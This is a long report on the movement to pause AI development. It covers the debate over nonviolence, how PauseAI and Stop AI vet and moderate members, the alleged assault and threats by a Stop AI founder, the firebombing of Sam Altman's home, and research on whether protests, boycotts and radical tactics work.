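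He then argued that attacks would backfire by helping critics discredit the movement and giving governments an excuse to suppress dissent. Governments might also treat AI as a national security matter, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder. This risk matters most to protesters who want a treaty between the United States and China, because security agencies rarely accept foreign inspectors.

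Krueger then cited research on past movements to support nonviolence, but admitted it was unclear how far the findings applied. The best-known studies cover campaigns to win independence or overthrow a government, while AI protesters want a change of policy. He guessed that nonviolence matters even more for them.

Critics say that a belief in imminent extinction is bound to produce violence. Krueger replied that environmentalism, a much larger and older movement, has produced very little violence against people. He suspected that movements usually turn violent when someone violently oppresses their members, but he acknowledged exceptions, including people who bombed abortion clinics and believed they were preventing the murder of unborn children. That exception is close to the AI case because the bombers also thought they were saving lives that the law refused to protect. Such a belief can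 lead some people to violence without any oppression, even if most people who hold it remain peaceful.

Krueger also counts attacks on property as violence. Many other people do too, he argued, so a movement that burned down an empty building could not save its reputation by arguing that arson isn't violence. A few acts, mostly arson and driving spikes into trees to stop loggers, had been enough to get environmentalists labeled "ecoterrorists". Attacks on property can also escalate, since the law often lets owners use reasonable force to defend their property, and fires can hurt people the arsonist did not mean to hurt. Krueger made an exception for minor vandalism such as graffiti, which does not involve force.

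Krueger concluded that people worried about AI should keep arguing for nonviolence and denounce anyone who encourages attacks, while accepting that nobody can fully control a voluntary movement. One reader thought the essay was too confident, because Krueger had called it "simply a fact" that AI poses unacceptable risks. The reader pointed out that "unacceptable" is a judgement, and that people with dangerous ideologies also regard their core beliefs as facts. The reader did not think the campaign for a pause was dangerous, but wanted Krueger to defend it with better arguments.

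### Whether violence would still be wrong if extinction were near

The taunt contains a serious argument. Most people think a bystander may use force to stop a gunman who is about to fire into a crowd. If an AI company is about to kill everyone, its executives seem to be in the gunman's position. Protesters who accept that police may shoot the gunman cannot reply that violence is always wrong.

They can reply that defensive force must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of stopping the threat, and fall on someone responsible for it. A fire at an office could kill a cleaner, and a firebomb at a house could kill a child. Even if the danger from AI is real, neither of them is responsible for it.

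This argument is weaker when an attack targets only an executive. An executive who knew that his company would kill everyone and carried on would bear some responsibility, although many executives believe their work makes AI safer. People who think deliberate killing is always wrong would still oppose such an attack. But many people who take moral rules seriously think a large enough disaster can override them, so the case for nonviolence should not depend on the rule against killing alone.

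Protesters can also answer the case for violence by pointing to uncertainty. A would-be attacker has to be right that AI will cause extinction, that it will happen soon, that his target matters, that the attack would prevent it and that nothing peaceful would. If he has an 80% chance of being right about each, and the five are independent, he has only about a 33% chance of being right about all of them. Even if protesters grant the first two, he has only about a 51% chance of being right about the other three. As with the necessity defence, people with the opposite fear could also use the attacker's reasoning, for instance to justify attacking PauseAI for delaying new medicines.

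A backlash against an attack could make extinction more likely, so the eight billion lives at stake count against violence as well as for it. The attacker may answer that so many lives justify taking even a small chance of success, but this leaves out the backlash. Suppose an attack lowers the chance of extinction by *a* and the backlash raises it by *b*. The expected number of lives saved is then (*a* − *b*) × 8 billion, minus anyone the attack itself kills. Leaving those deaths aside, the attack loses 8,000 lives on average if *a* is one in a million and *b* is two in a million, and saves 8,000 if the numbers are reversed. Enormous stakes make it more important to know whether *a* or *b* is larger, but they do not in themselves favour violence.

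*b* is probably larger. Several companies in at least two countries build frontier models, so an attack on one would leave the rest working and might persuade governments to protect them. A lasting halt would need governments and specialists to cooperate. Many of the companies' employees have asked for such cooperation in the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, and an attack on their colleagues would probably lose the movement their support. The argument is stronger if extinction is near, because the movement would have less time to repair the damage.

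The practical argument against violence would fail in a hypothetical case where one killing was certain to stop dangerous AI permanently. Only an absolute moral rule would then forbid the killing, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether such rules hold when billions of lives are at stake. No protester is in that position, and anyone who believes he is has probably misjudged how many companies, governments and copies of the technology he would have to stop.

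### Pledges, vetting, moderation and expulsion

Arguments against violence do not stop everyone, so groups also need ways to enforce their rules. PauseAI US makes volunteers sign an agreement to be nonviolent and obey the law. Signing will not stop someone who has decided to break the agreement, but it lets organisers remove that person without arguing about what the rules were. Elmore told Goldman that the group also vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid any association with extreme views.

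When somebody reports a problem under PauseAI's safeguarding protocol, a designated officer assesses the risk, keeps a confidential record and chooses a response. Responses range from an informal talk to a permanent ban or a referral to the authorities. The officer can suspend a person while looking into the report. If there is a risk of serious harm, the officer can tell the police without the consent of the person who made the report. Moderators on Discord, the chat platform where many volunteers meet, must pass on safeguarding concerns.

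PauseAI wrote the protocol mostly to address harassment and protect children, but the procedure would also work for a volunteer who talked about attacking a company. It is weaker for complaints about the officer or a senior leader. These are supposed to go to an outside adviser or board member, but the published version lists that person's name only as "to be confirmed". Stop AI's worst crisis involved one of its founders, so complaints about leaders are the ones that most need an independent person to handle them.

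Stop AI expelled Kirchner in November 2025 after he allegedly assaulted a colleague. It also blocked his access to its money and warned the police and the major AI companies. City Journal credited the group for alerting the police, though it compared the group's outlook with that of obsessive climate activists. Organisations that do not protest have enforced similar limits on speech. Transformer reported that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, hired the podcaster John Sherman earlier in 2025, then parted with him after learning that he had called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the risk.

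Expulsion protects a group's members and reputation, but it may not make the expelled person less dangerous, because he loses colleagues who might have calmed him down or noticed that he was getting worse. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) argues that without peaceful movements, desperate individuals would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that her group's work gives people "something other than violence to do". If they are right, groups should save expulsion for serious cases and warn the police when they use it, as Stop AI did.

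### The limits of an open forum

PauseAI lists "transparency by default" among its values and lets anyone attend its meetings or join its Discord server. This openness helps a volunteer group grow, but it also lets strangers post on the server without signing or promising anything.

Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of attacking Altman's home, had been on the server for about two years and had posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, according to PauseAI, but moderators thought one was ambiguous and gave him a warning. They banned him only after the attack. A moderator then began deleting his messages, as was normal for a banned user, but stopped when the group realised investigators might need them. A group that wants to help the police should save a user's messages before banning them.

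He had also joined Stop AI's forum, where he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he got a firm "yes" and stopped posting. The rule kept violent talk off the forum, but it also gave him a reason to keep quiet, so the moderators learned nothing more about him. They might have learned more by talking to him privately, though volunteers cannot interview every newcomer who asks an odd question.

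Stricter moderation would not find many attackers either. Suppose a forum has 10,000 members and one of them is dangerous. If moderators flag a dangerous person 90% of the time and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, they would probably flag the dangerous member, but also about 100 harmless ones. If they reported everyone they flagged to the police, more than 99% of those people would be harmless. Moderators can remove a threat when they see one, but they cannot reliably identify a future attacker from a few ambiguous messages. PauseAI likewise says that no organisation can "predict or control the actions of every person" who joins a public server.

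Some critics think the rules don't address the real problem. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but keeps "raising the stakes about doom", and that frightened young followers can become radicalised without anyone telling them to attack. PauseAI asks protesters in its code to offer hope, but it cannot stop them talking about extinction, because that risk is the reason the group exists. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring their concerns could cause resentment and, in a few cases, extreme behaviour.

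PauseAI US partly addresses the problem by organising its protests in channels separate from the public server. Elmore said Moreno-Gama never got further towards becoming a volunteer. This kept him out of the group's protests but could not stop him from going to Altman's house.

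## Threats and violence, and how the groups responded

Two men linked to the protest groups have been accused of threatening or attacking people at OpenAI. Sam Kirchner co-founded Stop AI, and Daniel Moreno-Gama occasionally posted on PauseAI's server and briefly joined Stop AI's forum. No conviction is known in either case.

### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

The first case began in the week of 17 November 2025. Kirchner assaulted a member who refused to give him access to funds, according to a Stop AI statement reposted with WIRED's article. Goldman identifies the member as Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, and writes that Kirchner had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. According to Stop AI, Kirchner's remarks and erratic behaviour made the victim fear that he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies.

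Transformer reported that the colleague had stopped Kirchner from trying to buy weapons. In its own statement, Stop AI mentioned a weapon only as something the victim feared, and said it did not believe Kirchner had one or could get one.

Members met him later that day. They say he accepted responsibility, agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done, and was still in contact with them on the evening of Thursday 20 November. He was due to speak at a press conference the next morning with Wynd Kaufmyn and Guido Reichstadter, his co-defendants in the blockade case, but members found his West Oakland home unlocked and empty. He had left his phone and laptop behind, according to a fellow activist quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*.

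Shortly before 11 that morning, San Francisco police received a 911 call about a man near OpenAI's offices. Callers said he had threatened to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". OpenAI told its staff in the city to stay inside, circulated pictures of him, and advised anyone leaving to take off their badge. A senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of an active threat.

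Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. It had been warning the police and the companies about Kirchner, so one guess is that the callers were passing on fears about what he might do. In early December the police warned that he could be armed and dangerous. He was still missing in mid-April 2026. His disappearance, his missed court hearing and the warrant for his arrest are well established. The allegations of assault and threats come only from Stop AI and from callers whose evidence no court is known to have heard.

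### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate alight. Security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026). As of early May, officials had not said whether Altman was home at the time.

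Prosecutors say the attacker was Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who attended community college and worked part-time at a pizzeria. They allege he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, tried to break in, and threatened to burn the building and kill the people inside. Police arrested him there and say he was carrying a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction", called for killing AI executives, and listed names and addresses. According to court filings quoted in Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), he wrote that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill.

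The man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces two federal charges, with maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years. Several reports describe the second federal charge as possession of an unregistered gun. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* calls it possession of an unregistered destructive device, which is probably more accurate, because federal law counts a firebomb as a firearm.

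Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, attributes his actions to a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm". Attempted murder requires an intention to kill. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, Ward accuses prosecutors of turning a vandalism case into attempted murder to win a billionaire's support. The prosecutor at the bail hearing called suggestions of special treatment "offensive and untrue", and said that Moreno-Gama had planned the journey for weeks and that it was luck that nobody died.

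The judge at that hearing, Kenneth Wine, kept Moreno-Gama in custody. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that Wine found clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public, but accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill. The decision was about bail. To convict him, a jury would have to find him guilty beyond a reasonable doubt.

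In July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyers were not pursuing diversion for now. Ward said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now getting treatment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. On 24 October, Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) reported that he had pleaded not guilty to the state and federal charges, and mentioned no verdict.

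### What the groups said afterwards

Stop AI expelled Kirchner and then, the day after he vanished, publicly disowned his actions. It ended its statement by telling him that its members cared about him and that, as far as they knew, he had not "yet crossed a line you can't come back from". The next words were "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this slogan was inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people had reason to fear an attack, and said Kirchner must never work on AI issues again.

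The personal part of the message is easier to defend than the slogan. A man who believes he has already ruined his life may see little reason to hold back, so it made sense to tell Kirchner that he hadn't. The slogan did nothing to calm him or the people at OpenAI. John Sherman, the podcaster who had lost a job over his remark about burning down AI laboratories, also urged Kirchner not to use violence, saying it would fail and damage the movement.

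PauseAI US condemned the threats and described its own purpose as delivering "a moral message, never a threat".

Both groups condemned the attack on Altman's home and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. PauseAI disclosed his 34 messages, and Stop AI said that several months before the attack he had asked on its forum about discussing violence. On 3 December 2025 he had written on PauseAI's server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Someone inviting people to a march could have written the same message, though it reads like a warning after the firebombing.

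Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that people were smearing her group by connecting it to the attack. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, condemned violence and intimidation of any kind. Altman published a photograph of his husband and young son, hoping to discourage further violence. He suggested that a critical profile in The New Yorker that week might have contributed to the attack, and wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified.

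In its April statement, Stop AI distanced itself from both its founders, saying it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025. Other accounts of Reichstadter's position conflict with this, or at least make it less clear. The press release for the conference on 21 November 2025 listed him among the "Stop AI defendants", and the following month Techdirt still described him as one of the group's two central organisers. In 2026 he spoke to Kaufmyn's supporters when her trial opened. Stop AI may have removed him in the last weeks of 2025, after which he continued to support people he had protested with. The group is the best authority on its own membership, but after the attack it had a reason to emphasise any break with its founders.

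### Other threats in 2026

Two days after the firebombing, somebody fired a shot from a moving car near Altman's home. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun. Without better evidence, this does not count as a second attack on Altman.

San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Wall Street Journal investigation *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). On 15 April, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that he needed to warn someone and that a senior executive was "going to be killed". He may have been making a threat or reporting one, and police did not arrest him. That month, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children as "punishment" for a supposed theft. His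 motive sounds more like a personal grievance than a political cause.

Another threat to Anthropic came from South Korea. On 24 November 2026, the day after Elliot Callender began his hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, a man in his forties told Claude that he would blow up the building. Anthropic alerted the FBI, and South Korean police searched his flat on 2 December. They found no explosives, and he said he had been joking because Claude's answers frustrated him, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI*. The report does not connect him with a protest group.

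### Whether talk of extinction radicalises people

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the AI Panic newsletter, blames both main cases on talk of imminent extinction, which can make almost any sacrifice seem small to a young, anxious follower. She makes this argument in her Techdirt article and her comments to Goldman.

Much of Weiss-Blatt's evidence comes from Stop AI. In September 2024, Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AI developers with precautions proportional to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head". The group said its blockades were an attempt to slow OpenAI's "attempted murder" of every living thing. Kirchner said on Sherman's podcast that he was willing to die for the cause. He also wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with attempted murder. In December 2024, almost a year before Kirchner disappeared, Weiss-Blatt publicly asked whether Stop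 AI was creating the next Unabomber, the American who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against modern technology.

That early warning counts in her favour. Calling someone a murderer goes further than calling his work dangerous, because many people think force is justified against a murderer. But Kirchner was one of the leaders producing the rhetoric, so he is a poor example of a follower radicalised by it. His case is more direct evidence that someone who holds these beliefs can lose faith in nonviolence.

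Moreno-Gama fits her description better. He was young and frightened of AI, and had belonged to PauseAI's server for about two years. But he posted fewer than three messages every two months on average, which doesn't measure how much he read there or elsewhere. Weiss-Blatt also points to *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a 2024 documentary by Sherman in which Elmore urges activists to understand how little time may be left. Moreno-Gama's phrase "close to midnight" recalls the title, but midnight has been a common image for catastrophe since scientists introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947. The film received about 60,000 views before it disappeared from YouTube. If it moves people to violence at all, it does so very rarely, though a single attacker could kill someone.

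The groups reply that they clearly forbid violence and give frightened people something peaceful to do. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also said AI could cause extinction, so people can pick up the fear without meeting an activist. The groups could add that a true warning does not become false because one listener reacts badly to it. Weiss-Blatt would not accept that the warning is true, because she considers the talk of extinction misleading as well as dangerous. The disagreement about radicalisation is therefore partly about AI itself, since people who think extinction is a serious possibility will tolerate more risk from warning about it than people who think the danger is imaginary.

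This kind of criticism has also come from a supporter of Stop AI. Emile Torres, a prominent critic of the AI safety movement, warned in 2025 that some of its members might start talking about targeted killings, and mostly blamed Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings. Torres was one of Stop AI's best-known supporters, according to Transformer, and denounced the violence allegedly committed by one of the group's founders.

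Mauro Lubrano's distinction between campaigners for regulation and violent opponents of technology is a good reason not to treat PauseAI as a future terrorist organisation. But it only partly answers Weiss-Blatt, who worries about how a few listeners respond. His point about the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the nineteenth century, is a stronger reply. He says they objected to how machines were disrupting their lives and became violent after nobody listened. If he is right, silencing peaceful campaigners could make attacks more likely.

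The companies' own language may contribute too. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the view that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. An activist may convince someone that AI will kill his family, and an executive may convince the same person that no vote or protest will stop it.

### The evidence on either side

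The broadest review of the violence so far is *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. According to Exame's summary, it identifies two attacks that meet its definition of terrorism, both in April 2026, and finds no link between them and no organised campaign. Its definition requires an intention to kill, which the prosecution still has to prove in Moreno-Gama's case.

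The other attack had no obvious link to fears of extinction. On 6 April someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had supported a $500 million data centre that some residents opposed because of its pollution and its use of water and electricity. Police had arrested nobody by late October. Opponents of surveillance had also destroyed more than 240 AI-equipped number plate cameras across the United States by early September. Evidently, people can turn to violence or sabotage over AI without believing that it will kill everyone.

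Fear of mass death does not usually lead to violence. The movement against nuclear weapons and nuclear power during the Cold War warned of catastrophe for decades and stayed mostly peaceful, although some activists damaged property. This is some evidence against a strong version of Weiss-Blatt's claim, but it cannot rule out an effect on a very small number of unstable people.

A forum's link to an attacker is also weak evidence that the forum changed him, because people who are already frightened of AI are more likely to join. Suppose that in a country of 100 million adults, ten people are going to attack someone over AI whatever they read, and three of them join a forum with 10,000 members. Forum members are then more than 4,000 times as likely as other adults to be attackers, even though the forum has influenced nobody. The same numbers could result if the forum had prevented attacks.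 If twelve people had originally intended to attack someone, and the forum had calmed two of the five who joined, there would still be three attackers inside it and seven outside.

Better evidence would come from following people over time. Researchers could ask new members of these groups whether violence is ever justified, ask again a year later, and compare their answers with those of equally frightened people who never joined. If support for violence rose only among the members, Weiss-Blatt would have a much stronger case. If it fell among them, the groups would be right that they give people a safer outlet. Researchers could also check whether threats become less common after a group stops calling executives murderers, but there are far too few known cases to do this now.

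Moreno-Gama's prosecution might reveal more about one person. Ward says Moreno-Gama began seeing a psychiatrist in February 2026, but he had been on PauseAI's server since about spring 2024. His messages and medical records could show whether his views hardened before he became ill or he turned to violence only during the illness. Prosecutors complained in May that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. A diagnosis alone would not refute Weiss-Blatt, who is most concerned about vulnerable people, because a person in a psychotic state may build delusions out of what he has read.

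The Washington study also lists developments that would be cause for greater concern, including attackers copying one another, extremist communities openly supporting violence, and more people believing that elections and protest cannot stop AI. The last is a problem for campaigners who say both that extinction is near and that politicians are ignoring them. But they can say that AI may kill everyone without calling its developers murderers or saying they deserve to be shot, and even weak evidence that such language is dangerous is enough reason to leave it out.

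## What research on other protests shows

Stop AI takes its 3.5% target from research on revolutions. Social scientists have also studied protests against companies, boycotts, and how blocking roads affects public opinion. Those protests are more like the ones outside OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Campaigns to topple governments

Political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, mostly attempts to overthrow a government or win independence. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Popular accounts of their research, such as *The '3.5% rule'* (Robson, 2019), add that nonviolent protests involving 3.5% of the population have never failed.

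*Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) describes the rule as a tendency. Chenoweth no longer says that movements never fail once 3.5% of the population takes part, because a movement in Bahrain failed between 2011 and 2014 even though over 6% took part at its peak. Most of the nonviolent mass movements that succeeded did so without reaching 3.5%.

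It is also unclear how much the crowds themselves contribute to a movement's success. Commons Library quotes Chenoweth's warning that a very large crowd is usually the "tip of the iceberg", with much wider support behind it. A government that faces 3.5% of its people in the streets may fall because many others agree with the protesters and have stopped cooperating. An organiser who got the same number out without that support could not expect the same result.

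The data have problems too. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) points out that they depend on accounts of very different movements, written in different periods and languages. Alexei Anisin argues that the data leave out failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions, according to the *3.5% rule* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Missing failures could mean the success rate is much lower than recorded. If 53 of 100 recorded campaigns succeeded, but another 50 collapsed before anyone recorded them, the true rate would be about 35%. Chenoweth and a colleague have since added cases and corrected errors.

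Findings about revolutions would apply poorly to companies even if the data were perfect. A dictator needs soldiers and officials to obey, and a mass movement can win by persuading them to stop. Anthropic needs researchers, investors, customers and chips. The twelve million Americans Stop AI hopes for could march without including many of the people Anthropic depends on, while a few hundred resignations might hurt the company badly without any street protest. The aims also differ, because a ruler's fall is a single event in one country, while a pause in AI development would have to last and to hold in several countries at once.

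### What rain revealed about the Tea Party

In *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, a correspondent said that protests have clearly changed policy in some dictatorships, but that clear cases are harder to find in democracies. One reason is that crowds are larger where a cause is already popular. If politicians in those places vote the way the protesters want, they might have done so without the protest.

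Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used the weather to get around this in *Do Political Protests Matter?*. The conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns were due. The data cover 542 counties that had rallies, with an average attendance of 815. Fewer people came where it rained. The researchers compared places where it rained with places that stayed dry but had the same chance of rain on an April day. Since rain on a particular day has nothing to do with local politics, later political differences between the wet and dry places probably came from the rallies.

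The size of the effect is a ratio:

effect of turnout = difference in votes between dry and wet places ÷ difference in turnout between them

If, for example, an extra 0.05% of the population turned out in the dry places, and the Republican share of the vote there was later 0.95 percentage points higher, then each extra 0.1% of the population at a rally would have added 1.9 points, which is the study's main estimate for the 2010 elections. At that rate, in a county of 100,000 people where 30,000 vote, 100 more protesters would have shifted about 570 votes, or nearly six each. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts.

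Madestam and colleagues repeated the calculation with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, when there was no rally, and no date gave an effect as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The weaker point is the assumption that rain mattered only by keeping people at home. It may also have cut speeches short, ruined the television pictures, or made those who did come less keen to return. If so, the estimate attributes some effects of a better rally to the number of protesters. The researchers argue that even then the results show how much the first rallies mattered.

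"Do Political Protests Matter? Evidence from the Tea Party Movement" also casts doubt on the idea that the rallies worked simply by showing politicians what voters already thought. Politicians would eventually have learned that from other sources, so the difference between districts where it rained on the day of the rallies and districts where it stayed dry should have shrunk, but it did not. A better explanation is that strangers met at the rallies, formed local groups, and spent the next year and a half recruiting and raising money. The Tea Party also had a major party willing to take up its cause and an election coming. AI protesters might form similar local groups, but they don't have a party of their own to vote for.

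### Protests and share prices

Brayden King and Sarah Soule studied 342 protests against publicly traded companies, all reported by the New York Times between 1962 and 1990, and checked whether the companies' shares then did worse than expected.

King and Soule used 239 earlier days of prices to estimate how each company's shares usually moved with the market. If the market rose 2% in a day and the company's shares usually matched it but rose only 1.5%, the "abnormal return" was −0.5%. They added up these daily figures from 20 days before each protest to five days after, starting early in case investors had heard about the protest in advance.

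The average total was −1.03%, but it was only −0.40% for the 274 protests that did not happen around the same time as a merger, an earnings report or other important company news. Individual cases varied far more than that, so nobody could tell from one company's share price whether a single protest had hurt it.

Stock prices fell further when protests got more press coverage, by about 0.1 percentage points for each additional paragraph in the New York Times. The median article had eight paragraphs. Protests about workers lowered prices by about four points more than other protests did, and protests about consumers by about five and a half points more. BYU News' *Stock prices drop when protests make headlines* reports that the researchers had also expected larger crowds and boycotts to matter, but found no effect for either.

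Crowd size may still matter. The average protest in the study had only about 90 people, and few were very large. The best estimate was a fall of 1.5 points for every extra thousand protesters, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The average protest was about as large as many of those at AI companies, which makes the study more useful here than research on revolutions. But it includes only protests that a national newspaper covered, so it probably exaggerates the effect of a typical protest. It also measures investors' reactions, not whether the company changed anything. Companies that had already been in the news often suffered less, probably because investors knew enough about them, and few companies get more coverage than OpenAI or Google. No one could apply the method to Anthropic yet, because its shares have not been trading long enough to show how they usually move.

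### When boycotts win concessions

Research on boycotts comes closer to measuring success. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011), which covers American boycotts from 1990 to 2005, cites past studies suggesting that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. Some concessions were quick and inexpensive. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement it considered racist, and Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses. Other companies defended their image without giving in. When Burger King faced a boycott over the television programmes it sponsored, it bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional values.

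The best predictor of a boycott's success was media attention. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that heavy coverage made concessions more likely, especially if the company's reputation had recently fallen. Lost sales are usually not the reason a company concedes. In the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King explains that people who denounce a company often keep buying from it out of habit, and that many boycotters were never its customers. Animal rights activists who boycott a fried chicken chain, for example, cost it very little.

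The QuitGPT boycott fits this pattern. Sam Altman offered to amend OpenAI's Pentagon contract during a week of hostile headlines, before anyone could have known how many subscribers would stay away.

In King's data, public demonstrations, celebrity endorsements and a formal organisation brought a boycott more coverage but did not affect the initial fall in the share price. That fall depended more on the company. Large companies were more exposed, but companies with spare resources could better withstand the pressure, and the leading AI companies are both large and rich.

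A success rate of a quarter is probably too high an estimate for an ordinary boycott, because it leaves out boycotts that nobody noticed. Reporters may also give more space to boycotts that already look likely to win, in which case the coverage would partly be a result of success. King suggested in 2017 that companies might do better to wait, because there were so many boycotts that none held the public's attention for long.

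### Extreme tactics and public support

Blockades get attention, but they may also put people off. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) tested this in six experiments (3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia). Participants learned about protests that varied in how extreme they were, where "extreme" meant that they seemed harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Extreme actions included blocking highways and vandalising property, and the causes ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion. People supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme. In five of the six experiments, they also supported its cause less.

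The same researchers found that observers thought the extreme actions immoral, so they felt less emotionally connected to the activists, identified with them less and supported them less. The "dilemma" is that actions that reduce support can also put pressure on institutions and make a movement better known.

James Ozden, who has studied Just Stop Oil's protests, objects that these experiments leave out much of the benefit of extreme protests. He points out that *Feinberg et al., 2020* showed every participant a protest, whether it was extreme or not. Outside the laboratory, far more people hear about an extreme one. Suppose a march reaches 10,000 people and wins over 2% of them, while a blockade reaches a million and wins over 0.1%. The march gains 200 supporters and the blockade 1,000. But the extra publicity helps only if the blockade wins over more people than it puts off. If it instead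 loses the support of 0.1% of its audience, it has 1,000 fewer supporters. The attention could still be worthwhile if it gets politicians to discuss the issue, which a survey of support would not measure.

### The radical flank effect

A group that loses support may still help its allies. A movement's more extreme groups can raise or lower support for its moderate ones, which is called the radical flank effect. Feinberg and Willer, two of the researchers behind the activist's dilemma, also helped produce some of the best evidence that the effect can be positive.

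Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description did not change. The first group had either moderate or radical aims, and it either marched peacefully or used much more extreme tactics. In the climate experiment, the radical version of the group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

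Average support for the moderate climate group was 69.3 out of 100 among people who had read about peaceful tactics and 73.2 among those who had read about radical ones. The moderates evidently looked more reasonable by contrast. The gain is real but small, about a seventh of the usual spread in people's answers. In the animal rights experiment, the radicals lost almost four times as much support as the moderates gained.

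The first group's aims, by contrast, did not clearly change support for the moderates. If the same is true of AI protests, Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI's demands look modest, but its demand for a permanent ban will not do so by itself.

The experiments have an important weakness, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes a contrast easy to see. Someone who hears about a blockade in February and a lawful march in July may remember only that AI protesters cause trouble. The radical tactics were also harsher than most of what AI protesters have done. In the animal rights experiment, activists blocked office entrances but also threw blood and entrails into the streets, so the results cannot show the effect of blocking entrances alone.

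Markus Ostarek and colleagues studied a real, nonviolent protest: Just Stop Oil's week-long disruption of the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), a review by Climate Emergency Fund, which funds climate activism. The researchers linked the rise to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil.

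The whole country could hear about the protest, so there was no comparable group of people who had not heard about it. News about a United Nations climate summit in Egypt that same month might also have increased support for environmental groups. The 3.3-point rise was measured over two weeks, which is too short to tell much about whether it lasted.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether moderates benefit. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two in which people read invented newspaper articles about a protest. In the first, with 485 people in Britain, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the second, with 455 people in the United States, it reduced support for the radicals instead. A preprint, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no benefit to moderates. Support for the activists and for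 climate policies such as a carbon tax fell, and it fell further as the tactics became more extreme.

### How a tactic can cost support and still help

Most of these findings are compatible because the researchers asked about different things. Reading about a blockade can make someone think less of the people who did it and better of a group that only marches, whether or not it changes their mind about the issue. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which blockading and defacing property put people off the activists but not off climate action.

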